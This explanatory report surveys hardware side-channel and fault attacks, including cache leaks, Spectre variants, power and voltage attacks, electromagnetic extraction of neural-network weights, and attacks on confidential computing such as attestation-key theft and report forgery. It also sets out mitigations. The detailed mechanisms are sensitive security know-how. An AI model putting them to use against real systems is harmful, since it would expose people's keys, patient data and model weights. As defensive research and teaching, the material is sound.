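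*В процессорах Loongson для Linux-систем обнаружили аппаратную утечку данных из L1-кеша* (Linux.org.ru, 2026) describes a hardware data leak from the L1 cache of Loongson processors. One instruction loads a 32-bit number into a 64-bit register. According to the manual, the other 32 bits are undefined, so programs shouldn't rely on them. In practice, they can contain data that other software left in the cache. In the processor's 256-bit registers, 224 bits are undefined, so 28 bytes can leak at a time.

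The attacker can read the data directly from the register, without relying on a wrong guess by the processor or measuring time. LoongLeak's discoverers, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, therefore class it as an architectural bug, and the mechanism supports that classification. Because the data itself is readable, LoongLeak fails the noninterference test even if the observer sees only registers and has no clock.

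This also makes it very fast, with an average rate of 315.8 megabytes per second in the laboratory. The rate was 6.2 megabytes per second when the processor had to switch between processes, and 4.5 when it had to switch between virtual machines. The team recovered the complete master key of an encrypted disk from the Linux kernel's memory. The attacker and the victim must use the same core, either at the same time or one after the other.

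SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) says that software can't feasibly fix the flaw, while Loongson says it has sent out patches. Both can be right, because software can reduce the leak without removing its cause. The kernel can fill the cache with harmless data before it returns to a program, which added at most 1.4% overhead in the discoverers' tests. Owners of a 3A6000 also have to turn off hyperthreading. Emulating the leaky instructions in software would be more thorough, but programs that use them heavily ran 10 to 21 times slower. Loongson has corrected the hardware in a new version of the 3A6000.

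Other processors based on the same design may need checking. Frontier India asks in *China’s LoongArch Vulnerability Raises Questions Over Russia’s Irtysh Processors* whether Russia's Irtysh chips inherited the flaw.

### Predictions that outlive the code

Branch Target Reuse, published in September 2026, is a new form of Spectre variant 2. It targets just-in-time compilers, which turn a program into machine code as it runs. Browsers use them to run scripts, and the Linux kernel has one for small filter programs that ordinary users can supply.

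These compilers often delete old code and put new code in the same memory. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that the processor replaces the code correctly but may keep its old predictions about where to jump. The attacker trains the predictor on one filter, then replaces that filter with another in the same memory. The processor then briefly jumps to where the first filter began, which may be the middle of an instruction in the second.

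x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. If a toy processor reads the digits 5142 in pairs, it finds instructions 51 and 42, but if it starts one digit late, it finds 14. The attacker can therefore hide a gadget inside a filter that looks harmless and passes the kernel's inspection.

On Intel processors, the attack read any kernel memory at 8 bytes per second with all the standard defences on. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes on a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04. At that rate, it read no more than about 2,400 bytes, because it followed the kernel's records from one process to the next until it reached the right page.

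The threat to browsers is less certain. VUSec estimated that an attack on Firefox could leak tens of bytes per second, but did not build a complete attack. Firefox has not fully deployed site isolation, so a complete attack might reach data from other tabs. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, the compiler's activity erased the predictions before the team could use them.

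Linux now flushes the predictor on every core when it reuses memory from an earlier filter, and Oracle has also added defences. The hardware manufacturers replied that the necessary mechanisms already existed and software should apply them.

### Can processors be both fast and safe?

Researchers often argue that nobody can prevent this class of attack without giving up the speed that speculation provides, but manufacturers prefer to combine many smaller defences. VUSec itself lists reasons to doubt how dangerous the attacks are: they are slow and unreliable, they require great expertise, and the attacker has to share a processor with the victim.

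How much the speed matters depends on what the attacker wants. The last column below is a simple division, using the 16 gigabytes of the language model that *GPUBreach* copied in about a minute and a half:

| Attack | Boundary crossed in the test | Bytes per second | Time to read 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | kernel to program | 503,000 | 9 hours |
| Spectre variant 1 | a bounds check within one program | 10,000 | 19 days |
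| Training Solo | kernel to program | 17,000 | 11 days |
| Branch Privilege Injection | kernel to program | 5,000 | 37 days |
| VMScape | host program to virtual machine | 32 | 16 years |
| TONTOU | kernel to program | 5 | 101 years |
| Branch Target Reuse | kernel to program | 8 | 63 years |
| LoongLeak | between virtual machines | 4,500,000 | 1 hour |

The slower attacks are therefore useless for copying a large model, whose weights are mostly in GPU memory anyway. The clinic's encryption keys are at much greater risk than its model, because even TONTOU could read a 32-byte key in under seven seconds once it had found the key.

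Meltdown and Foreshadow have been fixed in newer processors, which still run instructions out of order. LoongLeak did not involve speculation, so it needed only a hardware correction.

For variant 2, the evidence favours the researchers. Most individual repairs have imposed a manageable burden, but attacks keep getting past the combination. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports another attack that crossed privilege boundaries with every Spectre defence switched on. Oleksenko and colleagues write that manufacturers' claims about this kind of security are "routinely disproven". *SpecIBT* (2026) points out that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against even the Linux kernel, after years of work by many developers. Smaller projects have far fewer people to do this work.

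The manufacturers were right that a flush could stop Branch Target Reuse, and Linux developers fixed it that way, but they could add the flush only after someone discovered it was missing. A layered defence works only if software developers know about all the state the processor keeps, which is why Kocher and colleagues, like Heiser and colleagues, wanted manufacturers to specify what their chips may leak.

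Variant 1 comes closest to justifying the pessimistic claim. The processor can't identify which of a program's many checks protect a secret, so it either waits at all of them or risks running past one that matters. Davoli and colleagues propose a new instruction, dfence, that lets the program mark where protection is needed. The instruction holds back a single value until the processor has confirmed that its guesses were right, and lets everything else continue. On average, dfence slowed programs by less than 1%.

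The measurements used a prototype processor and encryption software in which programmers had already marked the secrets. A browser or a hospital database has no such markings, and almost any of its data might be sensitive. The result suggests that encryption keys can have strong protection with little loss of speed, if manufacturers adopt the instruction. For ordinary programs, nobody has yet shown complete protection against variant 1 without a slowdown that most owners would reject.

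## Power, voltage and radio emission

A barrier instruction can stop a processor from using a secret in work that it may later discard, but the processor must still calculate with the secret eventually. The power this takes depends slightly on the data, and the changing current gives off a faint radio signal. An attacker who can measure the power or the signal doesn't need the victim's program to leave a trace in a cache.

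### Why power use depends on data

The transistors in a chip act as switches. A wire between them holds a small charge when it carries a 1 and loses it when it carries a 0, so changing a bit means moving charge. A bit that stays the same uses very little power. Most of a busy chip's power use follows the formula

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *F*

*V* is the supply voltage, *F* is the clock frequency, and *C* measures how much charge the circuits hold at a given voltage. *α* is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, which depends on the data. If a register holds 0000, writing 0111 to it changes three bits, while writing 0001 changes one. The number of bits that change is called the Hamming distance. In some parts of a chip, power depends instead on the number of bits that are 1, called the Hamming weight.

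In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun explained in *Differential Power Analysis* how to use this to attack smart cards, the chips in bank cards and similar devices. The attacker puts a small resistor in the card's power supply and records the voltage across it, which shows how much current the card is drawing. Each recording is called a trace. Suitable equipment cost less than $400 at the time.

An attacker can sometimes recover a key from a single power trace. The old version of GnuPG targeted by the cache attacks squared a number for every binary digit of its key and also multiplied for every 1. If the two operations draw different amounts of power, the attacker can read the digits from the trace. Constant-time programming prevents this by running the same instructions for every key. The data still affects how much power each instruction uses, but this effect is much smaller and is normally lost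 in noise.

### Averaging away the noise

Differential power analysis recovers the small effect by averaging many traces. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, demonstrate it on a smart card that uses AES, the most common encryption standard. They recorded 4,000 traces, each with a different known input. AES begins by combining each byte of the input, *x*, with a byte of the key, *k*, and looking up the result in a public table, *S*:

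output = *S*(*x* XOR *k*)

The attacker guesses *k* and works out what the last bit of the output would have been in each trace. They sort the traces into two groups, predicted 1s and predicted 0s, and compare the average power of the groups. If the guess is right, the card handled a 1 in one group and a 0 in the other, so the averages differ. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the averages are nearly equal.

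On this card, the power reading at the moment of the lookup averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, on a scale from 0 to 255. Individual readings typically varied by about 10, so one trace revealed very little. As in the attack on Cloudflare Workers, averaging *n* readings divides the random variation by √*n*. With *N* traces split evenly between the groups, the noise in the difference between the averages is

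√(10.7² ÷ (*N*/2) + 9.7² ÷ (*N*/2)) ≈ 20.4 ÷ √*N*

| Traces | Difference between the averages | Noise | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.0 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.65 | 7.7 |
| 4,000 | 5.0 | 0.32 | 15.5 |

Quadrupling the number of traces halves the noise, while the difference stays the same. The attacker needs a wide margin because some large differences will appear by chance when they try 256 guesses and compare the groups at thousands of moments.

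The attacker can find each of the key's 16 bytes separately, using the same traces. That takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying every possible key would take 2^128.

Shielding a device or adding noise slows the attack but never eliminates the signal. If a shield reduces the signal to a tenth, the attacker needs 100 times as many traces. A more reliable defence is to change the key before an attacker can collect enough traces, for example by replacing it with its own hash after each use. Few products did this in 1999, and Kocher, Jaffe and Jun extracted keys from almost 50 products.

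### PLATYPUS: a power meter that any program could read

Power analysis of a smart card requires physical access to the card. But Intel processors have a built-in power meter, and Linux used to let any program read it. In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used this meter to carry out power analysis entirely in software.

The meter updates at most 20,000 times a second, while a laboratory oscilloscope can take billions of readings. A single AES encryption is too short to register, so the team had the victim encrypt the same data about 16 million times for each reading. For each key guess, they calculated the correlation between the measured power and the number of bits that would change if the guess were correct. With *N* readings, they treated any correlation below 4/√*N* as noise.

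In a quiet test, the correct key produced a correlation of about 0.018. Two million readings lowered the noise limit to 0.0028, low enough to recover the key. Under more realistic conditions the correlation was only 0.005, so the team took 16 million readings, which lowered the limit to 0.001.

| Target | Attacker | Measurement time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key in an enclave, quiet test | unprivileged | 26 hours | whole key |
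| AES key in an enclave, realistic test | unprivileged | 277 hours | 12 of 16 bytes, enough to find the rest by trial |
| AES key in the Linux kernel | unprivileged | 50 hours | 15 of 16 bytes |
| RSA key in an enclave | host | 100 minutes | whole key |
| Position of the Linux kernel in memory | unprivileged | 20 seconds | position |

The enclaves used SGX, Intel's technology for hiding a program's data even from the operating system. An attacker who controlled the host could make an enclave repeat one instruction many times, which gave much clearer measurements. This explains why recovering the RSA key took so little time, though that key had only 512 bits, and keys today usually have 2,048 or more.

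The AES attacks require the victim to encrypt an unusually large amount of data. The team's figures imply that the victim in the 26-hour test encrypted about 540 terabytes. Some disk encryption and network services might process that much, but the attacker also has to know or control the data.

Linux developers responded by letting only administrators read the meter. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls the host, so Intel also released microcode that makes the readings less dependent on data when SGX is on. An older Intel processor in the tests did not leak data this way because its meter estimated power from the chip's activity instead of measuring it. AMD processors have a similar meter, but the Linux software that gave access to Intel's meter did not support it.

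### Hertzbleed: turning power into time

Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* (2022) that blocking access to the power meter does not limit power analysis to attackers with physical access. Processors change their clock frequency to stay within a power limit, so data that takes more power to process can make the processor run more slowly.

Researchers ran the same instruction repeatedly on an Intel desktop processor, using numbers with 16, 32 or 48 bits set to 1. The processor switched between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz and spent more time at the lower frequency when the numbers contained more 1s. A calculation of 4.4 billion cycles takes one second at 4.4 gigahertz and about 1.023 seconds at 4.3.

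A constant-time program runs the same instructions in the same number of cycles for every key, but its running time can still vary because the key can affect the length of a cycle.

The frequency responds to the average power over several milliseconds, which is millions of cycles, so a single different bit has no visible effect. The team magnified the effect of a single bit in SIKE, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. They sent the victim inputs chosen so that, depending on one bit of the key, the calculation produced a zero and then continued with zeros until the end. Processing zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. By timing replies over a network, the team recovered complete keys from Cloudflare's SIKE software in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89 hours.

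Intel said that all its processors were affected, and AMD listed many of its own. According to the Hertzbleed website, neither company planned a microcode fix, and Intel published advice for developers of encryption software. Cloudflare and Microsoft made their software reject the dangerous inputs, which slowed the affected operation by 5% and 11% respectively. Turning off the processor's highest speeds kept the frequency constant in the researchers' tests, though it reduced performance considerably. But Intel said in a statement republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency centre, that the leak could occur "regardless of whether turbo boost is enabled or not".

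Mathematicians have since broken SIKE, so the attack's original target no longer matters. The leak remains, and in 2023 the researchers extended the attack to other encryption methods and to Chrome, where a web page could work out the pixels of another site displayed inside it. An attacker still has to find a calculation that magnifies the secret's effect enough to change the processor's frequency, and many programs may not contain one.

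### Plundervolt: making an enclave miscalculate

Power management can also corrupt calculations. Signals have to pass through a chain of transistors before the next clock tick. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and if the result isn't ready in time, the processor stores a wrong value. CLKscrew, a 2017 attack on a phone, caused such errors by raising the clock frequency instead.

*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses an undocumented control in Intel Core processors. The control lets an administrator change the voltage in steps of about a millivolt, and people use it to save power and reduce heat. An administrator can already read everything on an ordinary computer, so the attack is useful mainly against an SGX enclave, which is supposed to be safe even from an administrator.

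Lowering the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts, depending on the chip, its frequency and its temperature, caused errors. The errors affected multiplication but not addition, probably because multiplication uses longer chains of transistors. In one test, a processor calculated 2,883,520 × 8 as 6,290,944 instead of 23,068,160, because one bit of the answer had flipped. The attacker has only a narrow range of voltages to work with. On one chip, mistakes began at 130 millivolts below normal if the program repeated a multiplication a billion times, and the machine crashed at about 160.

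SGX encrypts an enclave's memory and checks it for changes, so a Rowhammer bit flip in that memory would stop the machine. Plundervolt causes the error inside the processor, before the result reaches memory, so the processor encrypts the wrong value and treats it as genuine.

One wrong value can reveal an RSA key. The key depends on two secret primes, *p* and *q*, whose product, *n*, is public. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for *p* and for *q*, then combine the results. If an error affects only the *p* half, the right and wrong signatures leave the same remainder when divided by *q*, so their difference is a multiple of *q*.

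Suppose *p* is 11, *q* is 13 and *n* is 143. The correct signature is 100, and an error in the *p* half changes it to 48. The two signatures differ by 52, and the largest number that divides both 52 and 143 is 13, which is *q*. Dividing 143 by 13 gives *p*. Murdock and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit key this way, and a variant needs only the incorrect signature. They also recovered an AES key in a few minutes from one correct and one incorrect encryption of the same data.

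The attack can also target calculations other than encryption. Programs often multiply to find where an item is stored in a list. In one test, a wrong result from this multiplication sent an enclave to memory that the attacker controlled, although the enclave's code had no bug.

Intel fixed the problem in December 2019 with updates that lock the voltage at its default setting, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. An enclave's owner can't trust the operator to install the updates, so Intel also changed attestation, the signed statement from the chip, to show whether the voltage control is off. The owner can then refuse to send secrets to a machine where the control is on. Users can no longer lower the voltage to save power on machines with the lock.

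Intel's fix stops software from changing the voltage, but an attacker with physical access to the computer still can. A separate chip on the motherboard supplies the processor's power, and Murdock and colleagues warned that it appeared to accept instructions without checking where they came from. A team that included some of the same researchers later attached a $30 device to the connection that carries these instructions and extracted keys from enclaves despite the fix.

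### Reading a neural network's weights with a probe

Many companies put AI models in cameras, cars and drones, where a buyer can open the case and take measurements for as long as they like. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. They removed the heatsink and placed a probe between components on the board, beside the chip, where it picked up the electromagnetic field from the changing current.

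The attack is a form of differential power analysis that recovers weights instead of a key. To compute a layer of the network, the GPU multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to a running total, one or a few at a time. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can guess the next weight and predict how many bits of the total will change. If the total is 4 (0100) and the next input is 2, a weight of 1 gives 6 (0110) and changes one bit, while a weight of 2 gives 8 (1000) and changes two. Over millions of different inputs, only the predictions made with the correct weight keep matching the measurements.

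The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers attacked | first two | first |
| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The attacker must already know the network's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers). The 16-bit test used random weights instead of trained ones, but this shouldn't much affect how weights leak. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, which a company can't do if it sells cameras to the public.

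The chip could add the products in a random order, or combine the data with random numbers, but either would slow the model down. Changing the secret regularly is the best defence for an encryption key, but it is much harder for a model because the commercial product depends on those particular weights.

In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to recover the architecture of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. The attack identifies one layer at a time, including its type, its size and the function it applies to its results. For each layer, the attacker compares the recorded signal with about 5,000 candidate signatures, using the layers already identified to choose the candidates. SciTechDaily reports that the technique recreated a model with 99.91% accuracy. The recovered properties do not include the weights, so the team did not copy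 a working model. An attacker could use the architecture to start an attack like BarraCUDA, or train new weights for it.

The researchers told Google about the weakness, according to their university, NC State. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) has since worked on adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a July 2026 survey, cites BarraCUDA as evidence that even Nvidia's closed commercial GPU software is vulnerable.

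### Why this doesn't yet reach the largest models

Horvath and colleagues did not extract a complete model. At six minutes per weight, extracting the five million weights of EfficientNet-B0 would take one GPU 57 years. Splitting the work among many GPUs would shorten this, so the team considers full extraction feasible for a rich company or a government. At the same rate, a model with a trillion weights would take 11 million years on one GPU, or more than a century on 100,000.

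Better methods could reduce these figures, but deeper layers are also harder to attack. With 8-bit weights, the GPU usually adds four products in one step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which means 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Choosing inputs that make three of the products zero would avoid this, but the team had not shown that it works in deeper layers.

Data centre hardware would also make the attack harder. The Jetson Nano's GPU has one group of cores and the Orin Nano's has eight, while a large data centre GPU has more than a hundred, and companies spread their largest models over many such GPUs. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker might need several probes for a single large GPU. The attacker would also have to remove the cooling system and take measurements for days without anyone noticing.

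Processing several requests together may give less protection than expected. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images together instead of one, the number of traces the attack needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The signals might be harder to separate on a larger GPU, which can do more of the work at once.

For now, someone who wants a large model's weights would do better to copy them from memory, as *GPUBreach* did. Electromagnetic attacks are a more realistic threat to small models in products that an attacker can buy.

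### Signals across an air gap

Some organisations keep sensitive computers off every network, an arrangement called an air gap. This blocks ordinary communication but not the radio waves that any changing current produces. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) notes that people have exploited such emissions since the Second World War. Wim van Eck was the first to publish work showing the risk with equipment that anyone could buy. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun mention that even a simple AM radio can detect strong signals from many encryption devices.

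Detecting a signal is much easier than recovering a secret from it. Close to a chip, the magnetic field from a small loop of current falls with the cube of the distance, so a probe ten times as far away picks up a thousandth of the signal. If the noise stayed the same, the attacker would need a million times as many traces, and the ten days of recording on the Jetson Nano would become about 27,000 years. Beyond this close range the signal falls more slowly, but it is already very weak.

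Attackers can pick up stronger leaks from farther away, and those leaks can be sound as well as radio waves. Lipp and colleagues cite an attack by Genkin and colleagues that used a mobile phone's microphone to recover 4,096-bit RSA keys from the sounds a computer made during decryption. The phone had to be close to the computer.

A covert channel can reach farther because a program inside the computer sends the signal deliberately, for example by alternating between heavy work and idleness in a pattern the receiver knows. Demonstrations typically cover a few metres and carry between a few bits and a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a 32-byte encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to send, and a 16-gigabyte model takes four years.

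A more distant receiver gets data more slowly because it has to average a weaker signal for longer, using the same kind of averaging that recovers a key. If doubling the distance halves the signal's strength, the receiver has to listen to each bit four times as long to get the same clarity. A channel that carries 1,000 bits per second at 2 metres would then carry 250 at 4 metres and 40 at 10. Walls and interference from other machines reduce the rate further.

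The attacker also has to get the sending program onto the isolated computer, perhaps on an infected USB stick or through a dishonest employee, and keep a receiver within range. PowerHammer, which sends data out through a computer's power cable, needs a receiver connected to the power line. These demonstrations therefore show that data can cross an air gap after someone has broken into the computer, but not that a stranger outside the building can read whatever the computer holds.

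## Confidential computing against the owner of the machine

A cloud company can read everything in an ordinary virtual machine that it hosts. Confidential computing is supposed to let a clinic use the company's servers without trusting the company. The processor encrypts the clinic's memory inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and attestation lets the clinic check what is running there before it sends any data.

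### What the products promise

Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is usually part of one program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a customer can run existing software with few changes.

AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP describes how AMD added its protections in stages. The original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, so a hypervisor that read it got only encrypted bytes. In 2017, SEV-ES added encryption of the virtual machine's registers whenever the hypervisor took over. SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that puts back old data or changes which physical memory the virtual machine's addresses point to.

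SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) explain in *STALEUS* that the hardware checks this table on every memory access. A small separate processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), sets the table up and signs attestation reports. TDX instead relies on the TDX module, trusted Intel software that manages the page tables of protected virtual machines.

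Nvidia extended confidential computing to GPUs with the H100, whose confidential version shipped in 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The GPU and a protected virtual machine encrypt the data they send each other. The clinic needs both to be protected because its scans pass through the virtual machine on their way to the GPU.

Attestation begins when the virtual machine starts. The chip calculates a hash, called the launch measurement, of the machine's initial contents. On request, it signs a report that contains this measurement and the versions of the chip's built-in software. The manufacturer has certified the signing key, so the clinic can check that the report came from a genuine chip. If the measurement matches the software the clinic expected, the clinic sends the key that unlocks its AI model. Intel's fix for Plundervolt relied on customers checking such reports.

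### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can offer three separate guarantees. Secrecy means someone who reads the memory chips learns nothing about the data. Integrity means the processor detects data it never wrote at that address. Freshness means the processor also detects old data that it wrote there but has since replaced.

A toy example shows why encryption alone provides only part of this. Suppose each memory location holds one digit, and the processor encrypts digits at address 200 with a secret table that turns 0 into 7 and 1 into 3. The clinic's program writes each patient's result there, using 1 for a tumour and 0 for no tumour:

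| Patient | Result written | Digit in the memory chip |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 3 |
| second | 0 | 7 |
| third | 0 | 7 |
| fourth | 1 | 3 |

An attacker who sees only the last column learns that the first and fourth patients had the same result. If the attacker was the first patient and knows their own diagnosis, they can work out the other three. This encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time. A block of that size can hold far too many values for a complete table, but many programs store values that have only a few possibilities. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted AI model weights from leaks of this kind.

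SEV-SNP encrypts the same value differently at different addresses, so a table matching ciphertexts to values at one address doesn't work at another. But *Heracles* (2025) points out that a hypervisor can ask the chip to move a page, and the chip then re-encrypts it for the new address, also deterministically. The hypervisor can therefore move two values to the same address, one after the other, and compare their ciphertexts to see whether the values match.

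Now suppose address 201 records whether an employee may log in, and its table turns 0 into 4 and 1 into 8. While the employee works at the clinic, the memory chip holds 8. When they leave, the program writes a 0 and the chip holds 4. An attacker who saved the 8 can put it back without knowing the encryption key. The processor then decrypts it to 1, and the former employee can log in again.

A check code on each value would give integrity but wouldn't stop this. If the processor calculates the code from a secret key, the address and the value, an attacker can't produce a valid code for an invented value. But the old 8 still has its valid code.

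To provide freshness, the processor can count how many times it has written to each address and include the count in the code. The old 8 has a code made with the first count, so it fails the check after the second write. If the encryption also uses the count, equal values no longer look the same once encrypted. The counts need protection too, and there are too many to keep on the chip. The processor can store them in main memory, protect them with a second layer of counts, protect those with a third, and so on until a single count is left, which it keeps on the chip.

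The first SGX processors used a tree of this kind to protect up to 128 megabytes. If each count covers eight blocks or eight lower counts, 128 megabytes of 64-byte blocks need seven layers, because 8^7 is about 2.1 million. A server with 512 gigabytes would need 11. Checking one read from memory can require a further read for each layer, so the protection costs more just where cloud companies want it to cover more memory. Intel and AMD left it out of their server products:

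| | Hides repeated values | Detects data altered on the memory wires | Detects old data put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SGX processors | yes | yes | yes |
| SGX on recent servers | no | no | no |
| TDX, default mode | no | no | no |
| TDX, optional stronger mode | no | yes | no |
| SEV-SNP | no | no | no |

The server products replace the missing checks with access rules, such as those in AMD's Reverse Map Table. These rules stop the hypervisor from writing forged or old data to protected memory. They don't protect against a device on the wires between processor and memory, because the processor applies them before a request reaches those wires.

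### Two addresses for one memory cell

BadRAM, published in December 2024, got around the access rules by making two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Each memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, which the computer reads when it starts. BadRAM changes the stored size so that an 8-gigabyte module appears to have 16. The upper addresses then lead to the same cells as the lower ones. If the Reverse Map Table protects a page at its lower address, the host can still reach it through the upper one.

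The BadRAM attack required equipment that cost about $10, control of the host and brief access to the memory module. The memory's contents remained encrypted, but the attacker could copy them and put them back later. Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes how an attacker could use this to replace the measurement of a virtual machine that contained a hidden backdoor, so that its attestation report showed the measurement of a genuine one. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

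Some memory modules from Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA let software overwrite the size they report, so an attacker doesn't need physical access. In August 2026, researchers from the universities of Birmingham and Durham presented Download More RAM, which changes the reported size from within Windows. Antipov (2026), in *Оперативную память научили «удваиваться», чтобы отключать защиту Windows* ("Memory taught to 'double' itself to switch off Windows protection"), reports that an attacker with administrator rights could reach a part of Windows closed even to administrators, then turn off Microsoft's antivirus program. Microsoft's fix of April 2026 blocks the published version only on computers with Secure Boot switched on. Download More RAM targets home computers, not cloud TEEs, but it shows that an attack can stop requiring physical access once someone finds a way to reach the same chip through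 software.

Battering RAM, from October 2025, got past the start-up check with an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker places between a memory module and its slot. The interposer behaves normally until the check has finished, then redirects some addresses to other memory cells. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost at under $50. The attack could read and write the unencrypted contents of SGX enclaves, and it falsified attestation on SEV-SNP. It worked only with DDR4 memory.

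The team that built the interposer said a defence would need a fundamental redesign of memory encryption, according to The Hacker News (2025). A more thorough check at start-up wouldn't be enough, because the interposer can change its behaviour at any time. A processor that checked the freshness of data would detect old data whichever address it came through.

### Copying a signing key from the memory wires

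WireTap, published the same month, uses an interposer to record the encrypted data that passes between processor and memory, without changing anything in memory. The attacker then looks for repeated values. The set-up costs about $1,000. On Intel servers with DDR4 memory, the attack extracted the key that SGX uses to sign attestation reports.

The attack exploits the way the signing calculation works. The chip signs with a method called ECDSA, which combines its permanent secret key *d* with a one-time secret number *k*. Every signature satisfies

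*s* × *k* = *z* + *r* × *d*

where *z* comes from the message, and *r* and *s* are the two published parts of the signature. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a very large fixed number. Take 11 instead, with *z* = 4, *r* = 5 and *s* = 2. Someone who doesn't know *k* can't tell which *d* is right. But if they learn that *k* is 3, the left side is 6, so 4 + 5*d* must leave a remainder of 6. The only answer below 11 is *d* = 7, since 4 + 35 = 39 = 3 × 11 + 6.

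Anyone who learns a signature's one-time number can therefore recover the permanent key from that signature. The signing program processes the number in small pieces, each with few possible values. The attacker can list how each possible value looks when encrypted and compare the list with the recording. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), about WireTap's successor, calls the list a "ciphertext-to-plain-text dictionary". Constant-time programming doesn't help, because the leak comes from the data the program stores, not the addresses it uses.

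Later that October, *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the method to DDR5 and so to current servers. It extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines, using standard parts that cost under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes, and either time is short enough for a technician's routine visit.

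AMD had already introduced an optional defence, ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a protected virtual machine. TEE.fail worked even with ciphertext hiding on, because the interposer reads the wires directly. A better defence would be probabilistic encryption, which encrypts the same value differently each time. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes all three attacks of that month to deterministic encryption. This explains WireTap and TEE.fail well, but Battering RAM also puts old data back, which probabilistic encryption would still accept without a freshness check.

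### What one stolen key can sign

An attestation key is more valuable than other secrets on a server, because customers rely on its signatures to decide where to send their data. An attacker who has copied the key can sign a report containing any measurement. The clinic would see a valid signature, a genuine certificate and the measurement of its own software, and would send its data to an ordinary computer with no protection.

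The forged report doesn't have to describe the server the key came from. Someone could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home over several weeks, and then use the key to forge reports about a machine in a data centre they have never visited. Physical security at the building where the clinic believes its model is running doesn't prevent this attack. The attacker still has to route the clinic's connection to the wrong machine, which a cloud company can do easily.

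A forum post reports that the TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification system gave it the highest trust level, "UpToDate". The team used such a report against a test copy of BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum transactions on machines that different people own.

TEE.fail can also be used to make false claims about GPUs, without extracting the GPU's own signing key. The customer normally relies on the protected virtual machine to check the GPU and pass on its report. If the report about the virtual machine is forged, an attacker's program can pass on a genuine GPU report while the work runs elsewhere. The team said this let attackers "run AI workloads without any TEE protections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The clinic might have paid extra for a confidential GPU and have its patients' scans processed on a normal one, where the operator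 can read them.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft, and recording signals leaves nothing in the server's logs. The clinic could also accept reports only from a list of particular machines. That would exclude a key taken from a server in somebody's home, but the clinic would need a list it could trust, and the obvious supplier is the cloud company.

Attestation can fail to identify the right machine even when nobody has stolen a key. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual protocol for encrypted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect the connection to a compromised machine while the customer checks an attestation report from a legitimate one. The team tested seven ways of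 tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. It is in the protocol, so developers can fix it in software, unlike the missing freshness check.

### DDRop: making a write disappear

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to work with second-hand laboratory equipment, which made the attack easier to notice. DDR5 sends its commands in a new format that makes Battering RAM's manipulation of addresses impractical. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that alters the contents of DDR5 memory at full speed.

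DDRop silently drops chosen writes to memory. It disturbs a write so that the memory module rejects it as faulty, then blocks the module's error signal. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, but the memory keeps the old data. In the toy example, the clinic's program would write the 4 that bars the former employee, but the chip would still hold the 8.

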